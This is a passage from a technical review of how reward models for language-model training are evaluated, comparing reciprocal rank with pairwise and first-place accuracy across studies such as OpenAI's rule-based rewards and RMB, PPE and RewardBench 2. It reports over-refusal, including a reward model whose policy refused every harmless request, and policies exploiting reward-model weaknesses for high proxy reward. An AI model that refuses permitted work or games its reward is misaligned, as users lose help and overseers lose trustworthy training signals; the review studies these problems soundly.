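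One candidate is heavy-tailed noise, in which extreme errors are much more common than under a normal distribution. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that when error is heavy-tailed, some policies get arbitrarily high proxy reward while being no more useful than the starting model, even under a KL penalty. When error is light-tailed, loosening the penalty lets the optimal policy become arbitrarily useful. The reward models they examined were consistent with light tails, but they warn that future reward models may not be. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proposes replacing the KL penalty with one based on Rényi divergence, a related measure of distance, and proves that this stops the reward from inflating without bound for a broad class of tails.

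A ranking test is bad at finding rare, extreme errors. Suppose that one answer in 10,000 contains something harmful that the reward model scores far above everything else. A test with five answers to each of 2,733 prompts would include one or two such answers, and they would barely change the MRR. Best-of-1280 would return such an answer on about 12% of prompts.

### Other reward models

No direct replication seems to have appeared by December 2026, but several studies have tested parts of the result on reward models that differ in more than label noise. Wen and colleagues themselves trained one set of reward models from Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and another on increasing amounts of data. Accuracy predicted the best-of-N results much less well in the second set, possibly because those models were too similar to tell apart.

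Later papers support the finding that reward models with similar accuracy can lead to very different results after training. *R-Align* (2026) compares two language models used as judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, with comparable accuracy on three benchmarks. Reward rose steadily during training against either judge, but the policy trained against Qwen3-14B kept improving while the quality of the one trained against RRM-32B collapsed. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), accuracy on RewardBench 2 correlated negatively with the true reward gained in training.

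Reward model benchmarks seem to predict an outcome better when they test for that outcome. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs in which both answers are good but only one suits the particular user. Accuracy on these pairs was a better predictor of how well policies served individual users than accuracy on earlier benchmarks of personal preference, after both best-of-N and PPO.

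### Criticism of reciprocal rank

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Reliability Metrics for Reward Models in Large Language Models*, object to MRR because it evaluates a reward model on a single answer per prompt. They had ten reward models rank 256 answers to each of 100 helpfulness prompts, using GPT-4's scores as the ground truth. When they replaced each reward model's top-ranked answer with its second-ranked answer, one model rose from ninth place to second and another fell from second to sixth.

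The other eight moved at most two places, and the best model stayed first. Five of the ten had MRRs between 0.047 and 0.058, which are too close to separate with 100 prompts. So part of the instability comes from using so few prompts.

Chen and colleagues propose averaging the true quality of the reward model's top quarter of answers instead. As a check, they measured how often the 64 answers that each reward model ranked highest beat GPT-4's own answer. Their figures allow a comparison that they did not make. Ordering the ten reward models by each statistic and by this win rate gives the following Spearman correlations:

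| Statistic | Correlation with win rate |
|---|---|
| Average quality of the top quarter | 0.90 |
| MRR | 0.72 |
| Pairwise accuracy on the 256 answers | 0.71 |
| Pairwise accuracy on ready-made pairs | 0.21 |

The 0.90 is inflated because GPT-4 produced both numbers by judging the same 64 answers. MRR and pairwise accuracy are tied again, this time on reward models that had not been deliberately damaged. The figure for ready-made pairs is low in large part because of RAFT-3B, which had the highest accuracy on them (83%) but nearly the lowest win rate. Chen and colleagues suspect that test data had leaked into its training. The study covered only ten models and included no policy training or safety prompts.

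Safety depends on worst-case performance as well as average performance. Viola (2026), in *Ninety-Six Percent Correct*, works out how bad the result could be at a given value of a statistic. If quality runs from 0 to 1, choosing the top-scored of K candidates can lose up to (1 − A) × K(K − 1)/2 on average, where A is pairwise accuracy. With five candidates and an accuracy of 0.9, the average loss can therefore be as high as 1, the full range of quality. For example, a reward model that swaps the best two answers on every prompt gets only one pair in ten wrong, but its average loss is 1 if the best answer always has quality 1 and the second-best has quality 0.

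The same reasoning gives a stronger guarantee for MRR. Whenever the reward model's top-ranked answer isn't the best one, the reciprocal rank is at most 0.5, in both the ordinary and gold-rank versions. The average loss therefore can't exceed 2 × (1 − MRR), however many candidates there are. Guaranteeing an average loss of at most 0.05 requires an MRR of 0.975 or, with five candidates, a pairwise accuracy of 0.995. This is an advantage of reciprocal rank, but the guarantee covers only a choice among the tested answers, not the new answers that PPO produces.

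### First place or the whole ranking

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) ran the closest follow-up in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*. They used 14 existing reward models and maths problems, where the correct solution determines which answer is better. To measure overoptimisation, they plotted proxy reward and true reward against the strength of best-of-N optimisation, then divided the area between the two curves by the area under the true-reward curve. A value of 0 means the curves coincide.

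They then looked for the ranking test that best predicts this number. When each problem had one correct answer and nine wrong ones, how often a reward model ranked the correct answer first explained 94% of the variance between reward models for one policy and 80% for another. Pairwise accuracy over the same ten answers explained 85% and 64%, and accuracy on a single pair explained 82% and 60%. Since MRR depends mostly on how often the preferred answer comes first, these results are indirect evidence that MRR can be a better predictor than pairwise accuracy when reward models make different kinds of mistakes.

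The advantage did not extend to PPO. Statistics that require the correct answers to outscore every wrong one correlated strongly with best-of-N results but less strongly with PPO results. Kim and colleagues think PPO depends more on a stable signal than on strict ranking. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) gives theoretical support for a difference. It proves that a reward model with a perfect ranking is always optimal for best-of-N, but can produce a worse policy than a less accurate one when training changes the weights.

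Kim and colleagues also ran a small safety test that measured behaviour. They computed pairwise accuracy for nine reward models on safety prompts, each with three better and three worse answers. They then used each model for best-of-16 sampling from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on WildGuardTest, a set of harmful and harmless prompts, and had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each answer refused or complied. The Spearman correlation between accuracy and correct behaviour was just over 0.6. With nine models, it would need to reach about 0.7 to be significant at the usual 5% level, and a straight-line fit was not significant either. The researchers attribute this to unstable judgements by GPT-4o-mini. In the same test, reward models that scored higher on the safety part of RM-Bench, an established benchmark, tended to select worse answers, and this negative correlation was strong.

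## OpenAI's rule-based rewards: ranking the ideal reply, then training for safety

Kim and colleagues tested safety with best-of-16 sampling, which leaves the policy's weights unchanged. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI measured behaviour after PPO and also tested how their rewards ranked a known ideal answer on safety prompts. Answering the question requires both measurements, but the study reports both for only a few of its rewards, and it measures ranking with an error rate instead of reciprocal rank.

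### From written rules to a reward

The researchers began with a "helpful-only" reward model, trained on answers that people had compared only for helpfulness, with no unsafe requests in the data. They then added a safety score, calculated from written rules, to the reward model's score.

The rules are built from propositions, which are true-or-false statements about an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "contains judgmental language". A language model called the grader reads the prompt and the answer and responds yes or no to each proposition. The reward uses the probability the grader assigns to "yes".

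The request determines which propositions should be true. Requests for malware, for example, call for a hard refusal, which contains only a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help. Requests involving self-harm call for a soft refusal, which acknowledges the user's feelings and encourages them to seek help. The model should comply with harmless requests, including ones that only look dangerous, such as a request to classify a hateful text. The propositions also define five broader classes, from "ideal" down to "disallowed", and the probability of each class is a further input.

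The total reward is a weighted sum:

R(x, y) = R_helpful(x, y) + w₁φ₁(x, y) + … + w_nφ_n(x, y)

Each φ is the probability of one proposition or class, and each w is a weight. There are 20 weights for hard refusals, 23 for soft refusals and 18 for compliance.

To fit the weights, Mu and colleagues needed answers whose correct order they already knew. They had a helpful-only language model write four answers to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a request that calls for a hard refusal, these might be one ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and one answer with disallowed content. For every pair in which y is better than y′, the loss is

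max(0, 1 + R(x, y′) − R(x, y))

Suppose the helpful-only model gives the disallowed answer 2 points and the ideal refusal 1.5. The loss is then 1.5. If the rules add 1.5 points to the refusal, it leads by exactly 1 and the loss is zero. A wider lead would still lower a Bradley-Terry loss slightly, but this loss would stay at zero. OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* explains that the rules should enforce safety preferences without changing the total score more than necessary, so that the ordinary reward model can still influence things like writing style. According to the post, OpenAI has used rule-based rewards since the launch of GPT-4.

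With so few weights, fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop. About 300 prompts per type of request were enough to reach a low ranking error.

### The ranking test

Before running PPO, the researchers checked the reward on held-out prompts. They compared the ideal answer with each of the other three and counted how often the other answer scored higher. For a single prompt, this error rate is (rank − 1)/3, where rank is the position of the ideal answer. It equals one minus pairwise accuracy, so random scoring gives 50%.

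Like pairwise accuracy, the error rate does not determine the MRR. For an error rate e of up to a third, the MRR can be as low as 1 − 1.5e, if all the mistakes come from prompts on which the ideal answer ranks second, or as high as 1 − 0.75e, if they all come from prompts on which it ranks last.

On prompts that call for a hard refusal, the helpful-only reward model did not separate ideal refusals, flawed refusals and disallowed answers at all, which is unsurprising because it had not been trained on any unsafe requests. The paper shows the model's error rates only in a chart, but no separation implies an error rate of around 50% and an MRR of around 0.52. OpenAI's *Safety RBR Gold Dataset and Weight Fitting Code* (2024) includes example answers with their reward model scores, so anyone could calculate reciprocal ranks for that sample.

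With the rules added, the error rates were much lower. They also depended on the size of the grader, which Mu and colleagues varied from XSmall to Large, a model comparable in size to GPT-4:

| Ideal answer | XSmall | Small | Medium | Large | MRR implied by Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard refusal | 5.2% | 0.9% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.996 to 0.998 |
| Soft refusal | 23.2% | 3.5% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.992 to 0.996 |
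| Compliance | 32.7% | 17.3% | 5.4% | 1.5% | 0.977 to 0.989 |

For compliance with the XSmall grader, the implied MRR is anywhere from 0.51, slightly below chance, to 0.75.

Judging by the percentages and their standard errors, the lowest error rates represent one mistake in 198 comparisons for soft refusals (0.5%) and about three in 1,060 for hard refusals (0.3%). With so few mistakes, the Medium and Large graders are practically tied on refusals.

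These figures probably also overstate how well the reward ranks answers. Mu and colleagues used the rules themselves, along with a moderation model and other filters, to check that each of the four generated answers had the intended traits, and resampled any that didn't. An answer that the grader misclassified was therefore less likely to enter the test. The policy's answers during PPO aren't filtered this way. The researchers also used the test error to choose how strongly to shrink the weights, though with about 20 weights this can't have mattered much.

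Like reciprocal rank, the error rate doesn't show which answer beat the ideal one. In the three or so mistakes on hard refusals, the higher-ranked answers could all be wordy refusals or all be working malware. Both statistics also ignore the order of the other three answers, so neither penalises a reward that ranks malware above a preachy refusal, as long as the ideal refusal is still first. The researchers separately plotted how far each kind of answer scored below the ideal one, and found that the combined reward put flawed refusals above disallowed answers.

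### Three policies after PPO

Mu and colleagues trained three Large policies. One used the helpful-only reward model. Another used a reward model that had also learned from human comparisons on safety prompts, by annotators who had detailed instructions. The third used the helpful-only model plus the rules. These are the rates of unsafe answers and needless refusals:

| | Helpful-only | Human safety data | Rules |
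|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers, WildChat | 30.7% | 0.2% | 4.0% |
| Unsafe answers, WildChat, judged by Llama Guard 2 | 14.3% | 1.2% | 4.8% |
| Unsafe answers, human evaluation | 6.4% | 0% | 2.7% |
| Needless refusals, human evaluation | 1.9% | 15.3% | 3.0% |
| Needless refusals, XSTest | 0.5% | 4.5% | 0.5% |

The WildChat prompts are 790 requests from real users that a moderation model had flagged as unsafe. The XSTest prompts are 198 harmless requests that contain alarming words, such as asking how to kill a Python process. Mu and colleagues left out the benchmark's unsafe prompts. The first row is based on the same propositions as the rules, which could favour the policy trained on them. Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta, gives the same order but a smaller gap.

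About 80% of the prompts in the human evaluation were harmless, so its results make all three policies look safer on harmful requests than they are. The reported percentages are consistent with 21 unsafe answers out of 330 for the helpful-only policy and 9 out of 330 for the policy trained with rules. If all of these answers were to the roughly 70 prompts that called for refusal, the unsafe rates on those prompts would be about 30% and 13%.

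The order by ranking error matches the order by safety for the two rewards that can be compared. The rules cut the ranking error from about chance to almost nothing, and the policy trained with them gave far fewer unsafe answers. But with only two rewards, the orders would match half the time by luck. The paper tabulates no ranking error for the human-data reward model, which produced the policy that was safest but also refused the most harmless requests. No single ranking score could therefore match both the order by safety and the order by fewest harmless requests refused.

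The two policies also differed in more than their reward. The policy trained with rules first went through supervised fine-tuning on the ideal answers, and its PPO prompts included unsafe requests. The helpful-only policy had neither, so some of its 30.7% may come from having no safety training at all.

Experiments on Medium policies separate these effects. All three policies below saw the same prompts during PPO:

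| Fine-tuned on ideal answers | Rules in the reward | Unsafe answers | Needless refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 10.8% | 4.4% |
| Yes | Yes | 5.5% | 6.3% |
| No | Yes | 4.2% | 11.2% |

(The paper's own table seems to have the two column headings swapped for these policies, since its text describes the opposite pattern. The figures here follow the text.)

The first two policies differ only in the reward, and adding the rules halved the rate of unsafe answers. This is the study's clearest evidence that a reward that ranks replies better can produce a safer policy. The share of refusals in the ideal style also rose from 0% to 77%. The increase in needless refusals is within the margin of error.

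The second and third policies were trained with the same reward, so they would have the same MRR on any test, but the third refused nearly twice as many harmless requests. Changing the ratio of PPO prompts that should be refused to those that should be answered also shifted the balance between safety and over-refusal, with the reward unchanged. A ranking score can't predict these differences because they come from other parts of the training.

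### Four graders

The study's best test of the ranking error is its comparison of four grader sizes. Mu and colleagues ran PPO on a Medium policy with each grader and kept everything else the same, so the ranking errors and training results are known for all four rewards. As the grader grew, all three ranking errors fell, as did needless refusals. Safety stayed about constant, and refusal style first got worse and then better.

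The ranking error on harmless requests therefore tracked needless refusals. It fell from 33% to under 2%, and the policy refused fewer of these requests. If needless refusals fell at every step, the order by ranking error matched the order by refusals exactly, which would happen by chance 1 time in 24.

The ranking error on hard refusals was less useful. Safety barely changed, perhaps partly because the error was only 5% even with the smallest grader, which left little room for improvement. Such a ceiling is likely to be common. Once a reward model nearly always ranks a refusal above a harmful answer, further gains in MRR come from distinguishing replies by style.

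But the ideal reply's rank didn't predict style either, which is odd, because the test mostly compares ideal refusals with flawed ones. Mu and colleagues think small graders mainly encourage refusing, so the policy learns to refuse well. Larger graders discourage needless refusals, but only the largest also recognises good style.

The graders' accuracy on individual propositions suggests another explanation. An ideal hard refusal must not contain additional content, and from XSmall to Large the graders judged this correctly 92%, 8%, 10% and 89% of the time, the same pattern as the style results. The fitted weights can compensate for a grader that is consistently wrong. The XSmall grader was right on only 44% of propositions overall, yet its ranking error on hard refusals was 5%. But the weights are fitted to the synthetic answers, so this correction could fail on the answers that a policy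 learns to write. The researchers didn't test this.

### The reward model that led to refusing everything

The human-data reward model in the comparison above was a second attempt. PPO against the first one produced a policy that got a perfect safety score but refused every harmless request in the evaluation set.

Mu and colleagues traced the problem to the comparison data. Annotators had instructions to collect varied answers to each prompt, but the instructions didn't specify how many harmless prompts should have a refusal among the answers. Only a third of the harmless prompts had a refusal as a bad example. The safety data, which made up just 1% of the reward model's training data, contained three times as many good refusals as bad ones, and the model ended up giving refusals of harmless requests almost the same average score as helpful answers. To fix this, the researchers replaced one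 of the poorer answers to every harmless prompt with a refusal and retrained the reward model.

A ranking test on harmful prompts would have missed this fault, and a test on harmless prompts could easily have missed it too. If the test candidates had come from the same annotators, two thirds of the harmless prompts would have had no refusal to rank. The reward model could have ranked the best answer first on all of those and scored a high MRR. The test needed a refusal among the candidates for every harmless prompt, which is easy to arrange once the fault is known. The researchers found it only after PPO had finished.

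### Who defines the ideal answer

In one of the experiments, some annotators preferred answers to self-harm prompts that gave a US suicide hotline number. Mu and colleagues considered this a mistake, because the number wouldn't help users in other countries, and their rules for an ideal soft refusal exclude such resources. A reward model that ranked the hotline answer first would score 1 on that prompt if the annotators defined the ideal answer and at most 0.5 if the researchers did. Rules make the judgements more consistent, although someone still has to write them. *RuleAdapter*, a 2025 paper on training safety reward models, gives disagreement among people as one reason that specific rules are increasingly used in place of overall preferences.

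OpenAI changed the definition a year later, in August 2025. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) described a new method of safety training, which the company used for GPT-5. Earlier models learned either to comply fully or to refuse, depending on how harmful the request seemed. OpenAI says that this works quite well for obviously harmful prompts but can work poorly for dual-use ones, where the same information could serve a harmless or a harmful purpose.

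In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for the electrical specifications needed to set off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. OpenAI's o3, which was trained either to comply or to refuse, answered in full. When the request was reworded to sound slightly more malicious, o3 refused in one sentence. GPT-5 withheld the specifications and pointed the user to safety standards and manufacturers' data.

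The new reward multiplies two scores:

reward = h × s

Here s is safety, from 0 for a severe violation of OpenAI's content policy to 1 for full compliance, and h is helpfulness, also from 0 to 1. An answer can be helpful directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal and offering safe alternatives. A bare refusal is safe but hardly helpful, and it gets 1, the lowest mark, on the four-point scale that Yuan and colleagues used to evaluate the trained models' helpfulness. Under the 2024 rules, a refusal was ideal only if it contained nothing else.

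The effect on reciprocal rank is easiest to see with made-up scores for four answers to a dual-use request. The last two columns show how a reward model that follows the older approach exactly would rank them, depending on whether it treats the request as harmful or harmless:

| Answer | s | h | h × s | Old rank, if harmful | Old rank, if harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 | 3 |
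| Refusal with safe alternatives | 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 2 | 2 |
| Judgmental refusal | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 3 | 4 |
| Full instructions | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 4 | 1 |

Under the old definition, this reward model has a reciprocal rank of 1 in both cases. Under the new one, the preferred answer is the refusal with safe alternatives. The model ranks that answer second, so its reciprocal rank is 0.5, slightly below the chance level of 0.52 for four candidates, even though the model itself hasn't changed. If a third of the test prompts were like this and the model ranked the preferred answer first on the rest, its MRR would fall from 1 to 0.83.

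The 0.5 also corresponds to a different reply in each case. If the old model treats the request as harmful, best-of-4 returns a bare refusal, which is safe but unhelpful. If it treats the request as harmless, best-of-4 returns the full instructions.

Multiplying the scores also changes the order of the other answers. An answer with a mild violation, say s = 0.5, and a helpfulness of 0.9 scores 0.45 and ranks above the bare refusal, whereas the 2024 rules put disallowed content last. This change may be related to the paper's finding that, on malicious requests about illicit activity, the policy trained with the new method was slightly less safe than a refusal-trained one. Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were mostly of low severity.

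In general, though, the new method did well. The researchers trained two models that differed only in the type of safety training, then had people compare their answers to 2,000 prompts on illicit behaviour, using their own judgement and without seeing OpenAI's policy. The reviewers rated 90% of the new model's answers as safe or borderline safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model, and gave the lowest safety rating to a third fewer of its answers. They found the new model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%. The gain can't be credited to the reward alone, because the fine-tuning examples also changed.

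Yuan and colleagues report no ranking test for their reward. If a test still counted the bare refusal as ideal, the new reward would get a reciprocal rank of 0.5 on the four answers in the table. The old reward, treating the request as harmful, would get a perfect 1. A developer who relied on that test would choose the old reward, although the human reviewers found the policy from the new training more helpful and slightly safer.

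## Three public benchmarks checked against trained models

OpenAI's study compared so few rewards that luck could account for much of the match between ranking errors and behaviour. The public benchmarks RMB, PPE and RewardBench 2 cover many more reward models. Each also checked whether high-scoring reward models led to better answers through best-of-N sampling, DPO or PPO. None used MRR as a benchmark score, and only RMB's check included a test of safety.

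### First-place accuracy

RMB and RewardBench 2 use first-place accuracy, the share of prompts on which a reward model scores the preferred answer above every other candidate. Because it gives no partial credit for lower ranks, it can favour a different reward model than MRR does. Take eight prompts with four candidates each:

| | Ranks of the preferred answer | First-place accuracy | MRR |
|---|---|---|---|
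| Reward model C | 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Reward model D | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 4, 4, 4 | 0.63 | 0.72 |

Best-of-4 sampling from these candidates would return the preferred answer on four prompts under C and on five under D. First-place accuracy is therefore the better guide to best-of-N when the other three answers are equally bad, but often they aren't. If C's only errors are ranking a clumsy refusal first, as in the earlier example of four harmful prompts, sampling under C never returns an unsafe answer, while sampling under D could return one on three prompts.

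First-place accuracy limits how much the MRR can vary, though. With four candidates, an accuracy of a puts the MRR between a + (1 − a)/4 and a + (1 − a)/2. At an accuracy of 0.60, that range is 0.70 to 0.80, so a reward model at 0.60 could have a higher MRR than one at 0.73, but not higher than one at 0.74. At 0.95, the range is only 0.96 to 0.98. A finding about reward models with very different first-place accuracies should therefore hold for MRR as well.

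### Harmful prompts in RMB

*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) scored 19 reward models separately on helpfulness and harmlessness. The harmlessness part has 1,021 prompts, mostly from real conversations in WildChat, and excludes any that Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, an old and weakly safeguarded model, answered safely. A range of language models wrote answers to the prompts. For each prompt, GPT-4 listed up to five features that a harmless answer should have, then graded each answer from 1 to 5.

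The grades separate refusals from harmful answers, and they also rank equally harmless answers by how much guidance they offer. This makes the labels more realistic but easier to dispute. In a sample of harmlessness pairs, human annotators agreed with GPT-4's choice 78% of the time, compared with 89% agreement on RewardBench's pairs.

RMB tests each reward model on pairs and lists of answers. Each list has a winner and at least two losers with lower grades, and the reward model gets credit only if the winner beats every loser. RMB has 1,677 lists for harmlessness. A reward model that assigned random scores would pass a third of the lists with two losers and a smaller share of longer lists. A language model that compared answers two at a time and picked at random each time would pass only a quarter of the lists with two losers, because both picks would have to be right.

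These are the results for six of the reward models:

| Reward model | Helpfulness, lists | Harmlessness, lists | Harmlessness, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (compares pairs) | 0.639 | 0.682 | 0.814 |
| Starling-RM-34B | 0.604 | 0.674 | 0.795 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 0.627 | 0.603 | 0.759 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (compares pairs) | 0.705 | 0.518 | 0.764 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 0.636 | 0.497 | 0.663 |
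| Gemini 1.5 Pro (compares pairs) | 0.536 | 0.299 | 0.661 |

GPT-4o came first on harmlessness, perhaps partly because a GPT-4 model wrote the labels. It still failed almost a third of the lists. Its MRR across all the lists can't be higher than 0.84, since each failed list contributes at most 0.5.

List scores were lower than pair scores for nearly every model. On harmlessness, the average gap was 0.16 for reward models that output a score and 0.22 for language models that compare pairs. Some gap is inevitable because the winner must beat every loser for a list to pass. If a reward model has a 75% chance of getting each comparison right, and its mistakes are independent, it passes 56% of lists with two losers and 42% of lists with three. When a model scores each answer once, its mistakes are less independent, because a high score for the winner helps against all the losers at once. This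 may explain the smaller gap for those models. A single neutral verdict also fails a whole list, and Zhou and colleagues note that the language models sometimes gave neutral verdicts on harmful material because of their own safety policies.

The choice of statistic can matter a lot on harmful prompts. ArmoRM and Gemini 1.5 Pro have almost the same pairwise accuracy there (0.663 and 0.661), but ArmoRM passed half of the lists and Gemini fewer than a third. ArmoRM's mistakes seem to be concentrated on certain prompts, while Gemini's seem to be spread over most of them.

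But cases like this seem to be rare. The rankings of the 19 models by pair score and by list score have a correlation of 0.93 for helpfulness and 0.65 for harmlessness. The harmlessness correlation rises to 0.91 without two models from the Skywork-Critic series, though Zhou and colleagues treat the lower figure as a real difference between the two goals. Each of these two models has the same harmlessness score on lists as on pairs to three decimal places, 0.614 for the larger and 0.578 for the smaller. Two such matches are very unlikely to be coincidences, so a copying error is the more likely explanation.

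The claim that reward models are rarely good at judging both helpfulness and harmlessness needs a similar correction. Over all 19 models, the two rankings have a correlation of about +0.67, so a reward model that judges helpfulness well usually judges harmlessness fairly well too. The correlation was −0.57 among the ten models with the best overall scores, but selecting models by total score tends to produce a negative correlation by itself, since a model that is mediocre at one thing gets into the top ten only by being very good at the other. There are still exceptions, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came first on helpfulness and was average on the harmlessness lists. A developer choosing among the best reward models would therefore still need the separate harmlessness score.

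A single harmlessness score also hides differences between types of harm. The six reward models that Zhou and colleagues examined most closely performed well on non-violent crime and specialised advice, but all did poorly on privacy and intellectual property. On prompts about sex, some exceeded 70% accuracy while others fell below chance.

Zhou and colleagues used best-of-5 sampling to check RMB against an outcome. They used each reward model that outputs a score to select one of five answers to each prompt from four external tests, including AdvBench, a widely used test of safety against adversarial attacks. They then compared the reward models' ranking on RMB with their ranking by the quality or safety of the selected answers.

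The correlations were positive, and generally stronger for list scores than for pair scores. RewardBench, the older benchmark, correlated poorly with the same outcomes. These positive correlations are the only direct evidence from the three benchmarks that first-place accuracy on harmful prompts has some connection to how safe the selected answers are.

This is weak evidence, though. The paper shows the correlations only in charts, and the axis of its summary chart ends at 0.6. RMB's leaderboard has eight reward models that output a score, and with so few, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.74 to be significant at the 5% level. The researchers left out PPO because it is slow and unstable, so no policy's weights changed.

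### Ranking answers and ranking language models

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, trained policies and had people judge them. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training against a reward model.) Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), has two parts. The first has 16,038 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous language models and vote for the better one. The second has 2,555 prompts from tests of knowledge, maths, science, coding and instruction following, each with 32 answers from the same language model. A program can check which answers are correct.

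For the training experiment, the researchers sampled 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and scored all 128,000 answers with nine reward models. For each reward model and prompt, they paired the highest-scoring answer, as the preferred one, with an answer from a randomly chosen rank, as the rejected one. The random ranks were the same for all nine reward models. The researchers then trained one policy on each set of pairs with DPO, so the nine policies differed only in the reward model used to select the pairs.

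This design is a favourable test for a ranking statistic because the pairs depend only on the order of the reward model's scores. Multiplying all the scores by ten would have produced the same policy.

The nine policies then went on Chatbot Arena with three untrained Llama models, and users cast 12,190 votes. The best policy, trained on the choices of Athene-RM-70B, scored 1216 and the worst scored 1172, each with a margin of error of about ten points. A 44-point lead on this scale corresponds to winning about 56% of votes. Four of the nine policies scored slightly below the model they had started from, which scored 1178. One of these was trained on the choices of Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, by far the largest reward model in the experiment.

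Pairwise accuracy on the human votes was the best predictor of these scores, with a correlation of 0.77. With nine reward models, the 95% interval is roughly 0.2 to 0.95. Their RewardBench rankings correlated negatively with the Arena scores. All nine were among the popular, high-performing models on RewardBench, so the older benchmark may no longer have been able to distinguish them.

Frick and colleagues also calculated Spearman and Kendall correlations for each reward model, and these had almost no relation to the Arena scores. The answers in the Arena pairs came from 20 language models. For the PPE correlations, the researchers used each reward model's preferences to rank those language models, then compared this ranking with the one from the human votes. MRR instead depends on how a reward model ranks the answers to a single prompt, so this result is not direct evidence against MRR.

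A reward model can rank language models well while being nearly useless at ranking answers. Suppose people prefer language model X's answer to language model Y's on 60 of 100 prompts. A reward model that always agrees with people ranks X above Y, but so does one that always chooses X, which agrees with people on 60 prompts. A reward model that chooses X on 60 prompts picked at random also ranks X above Y, although it agrees with people on only about 52. It gets the order right because its mistakes in favour of X cancel out its mistakes in favour of Y.

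The real figures show the same effect. As a judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the answer that people preferred in only 66% of comparisons, yet its ranking of the 20 language models correlated at 0.97 with the human ranking. Training takes place one prompt at a time, so it doesn't benefit when errors cancel out over thousands of prompts. The near-zero result therefore doesn't count against MRR.

Another PPE result might be relevant because it uses a measure similar to first-place accuracy. On the prompts with 32 answers, Frick and colleagues measured how often the reward model's top-ranked answer was correct. Unlike first-place accuracy, this measure allows many of the 32 answers to be right. It predicted the Arena scores less well than pairwise accuracy on the same prompts did. The researchers suggest that such measures may be less relevant to DPO, which trains on a fixed set of answers, than to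 methods with a higher risk of overoptimisation. The Arena votes also measured popularity, not correctness. Still, focusing on the top of the ranking didn't improve the prediction here.

The researchers' analysis of weak spots is more useful for safety. They computed each reward model's accuracy separately for categories of prompt such as hard prompts, maths and coding, and put the categories on a common scale. Then they summarised each reward model by a low quantile of its category scores instead of the average. For nearly every statistic, lower quantiles predicted the Arena scores better, and the correlation for accuracy peaked at 0.80. They think lower quantiles predict better because a policy can exploit any area where its reward model is weak.

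The improvement over 0.77 is tiny for a sample of nine reward models, so the argument rests more on the consistent pattern across statistics than on the size of the gain. If the argument is right, the average MRR over all harmful prompts is the wrong number to report. A reward model that falls below chance on prompts about sex, as some did in RMB, could still have a respectable average. Reporting MRR for each type of harm, and looking at the lowest first, would reveal the problem without any extra evaluation.

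PPE can't test this idea on safety because Frick and colleagues used a moderation tool to remove potentially harmful conversations from the Arena pairs, and also removed unsafe prompts from the Arena prompts they trained on. A reward model that gave top scores to bomb-making instructions would have lost little or nothing on PPE. Five of the nine reward models also appear in RMB, which allows a rough comparison. Their order by Arena score correlates at 0.67 with their helpfulness scores on RMB's lists and at 0.15 with their harmlessness scores. Five models are far too few to establish anything, but the difference is in the direction we would expect if the votes mostly rewarded helpfulness.

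### The safety and ties subsets of RewardBench 2

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) kept first-place accuracy in *RewardBench 2* and ran the largest check of the three. Its 1,865 prompts fall into six subsets: factuality, precise instruction following, maths, safety, focus (staying on topic) and ties. In every subset except ties, each prompt has one right answer and three wrong ones, so random scoring gives 25%. Leading reward models score 20 or more points lower than on the original RewardBench. The researchers took most prompts from unpublished user requests to keep the benchmark independent of the tests developers use to evaluate trained policies.

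The safety subset has 450 prompts, each with one answer that fully or partly declines the request and three that comply. For example, a user asks for a detailed guide to building a homemade tattoo gun, and the right answer refuses and explains the health risks. Because the right answer is always a refusal, the subset can't detect over-refusal.

Scores on this subset are already high. The 21 reward models at the top of the benchmark's published table put the right answer first on 88% to 97% of safety prompts, and 97% implies an MRR of about 0.98. The wrong answers may be too easy to spot. Malik and colleagues found that most recent language models refused these requests correctly, so the team had to get wrong answers from weaker models, a model chosen for its low safety, and simple jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals). Wen and colleagues' results suggest that PPO depends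 more on telling good answers from middling ones, which a test with easy wrong answers does not measure.

The ties subset contains 102 prompts with several acceptable answers each, such as a request for a colour of the rainbow. This is common in safety, where many different refusals may be fine. A reward model does well if every correct answer outscores every incorrect one and the gap between the two groups is larger than the spread among the correct answers. Suppose three correct answers score 5.0, 4.8 and 4.6, and the best wrong answer scores 3.0. The gap is 1.6 and the spread is 0.4, so the reward model meets both conditions. If the correct answers score 9.0, 6.0 and 3.5 instead, the ranking is unchanged, but the reward model fails the second condition because the gap is 0.5 and the spread is 5.5.

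MRR is 1 in both cases if a correct answer that counts as preferred ranks first, however the tester handles multiple correct answers. A policy trained on the second set of scores would have a strong incentive to produce one particular correct answer but only a weak incentive to avoid wrong ones. On safety prompts, it might learn to refuse in a particular style faster than it learns not to comply.

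### Good predictions for best-of-N, poor ones for PPO

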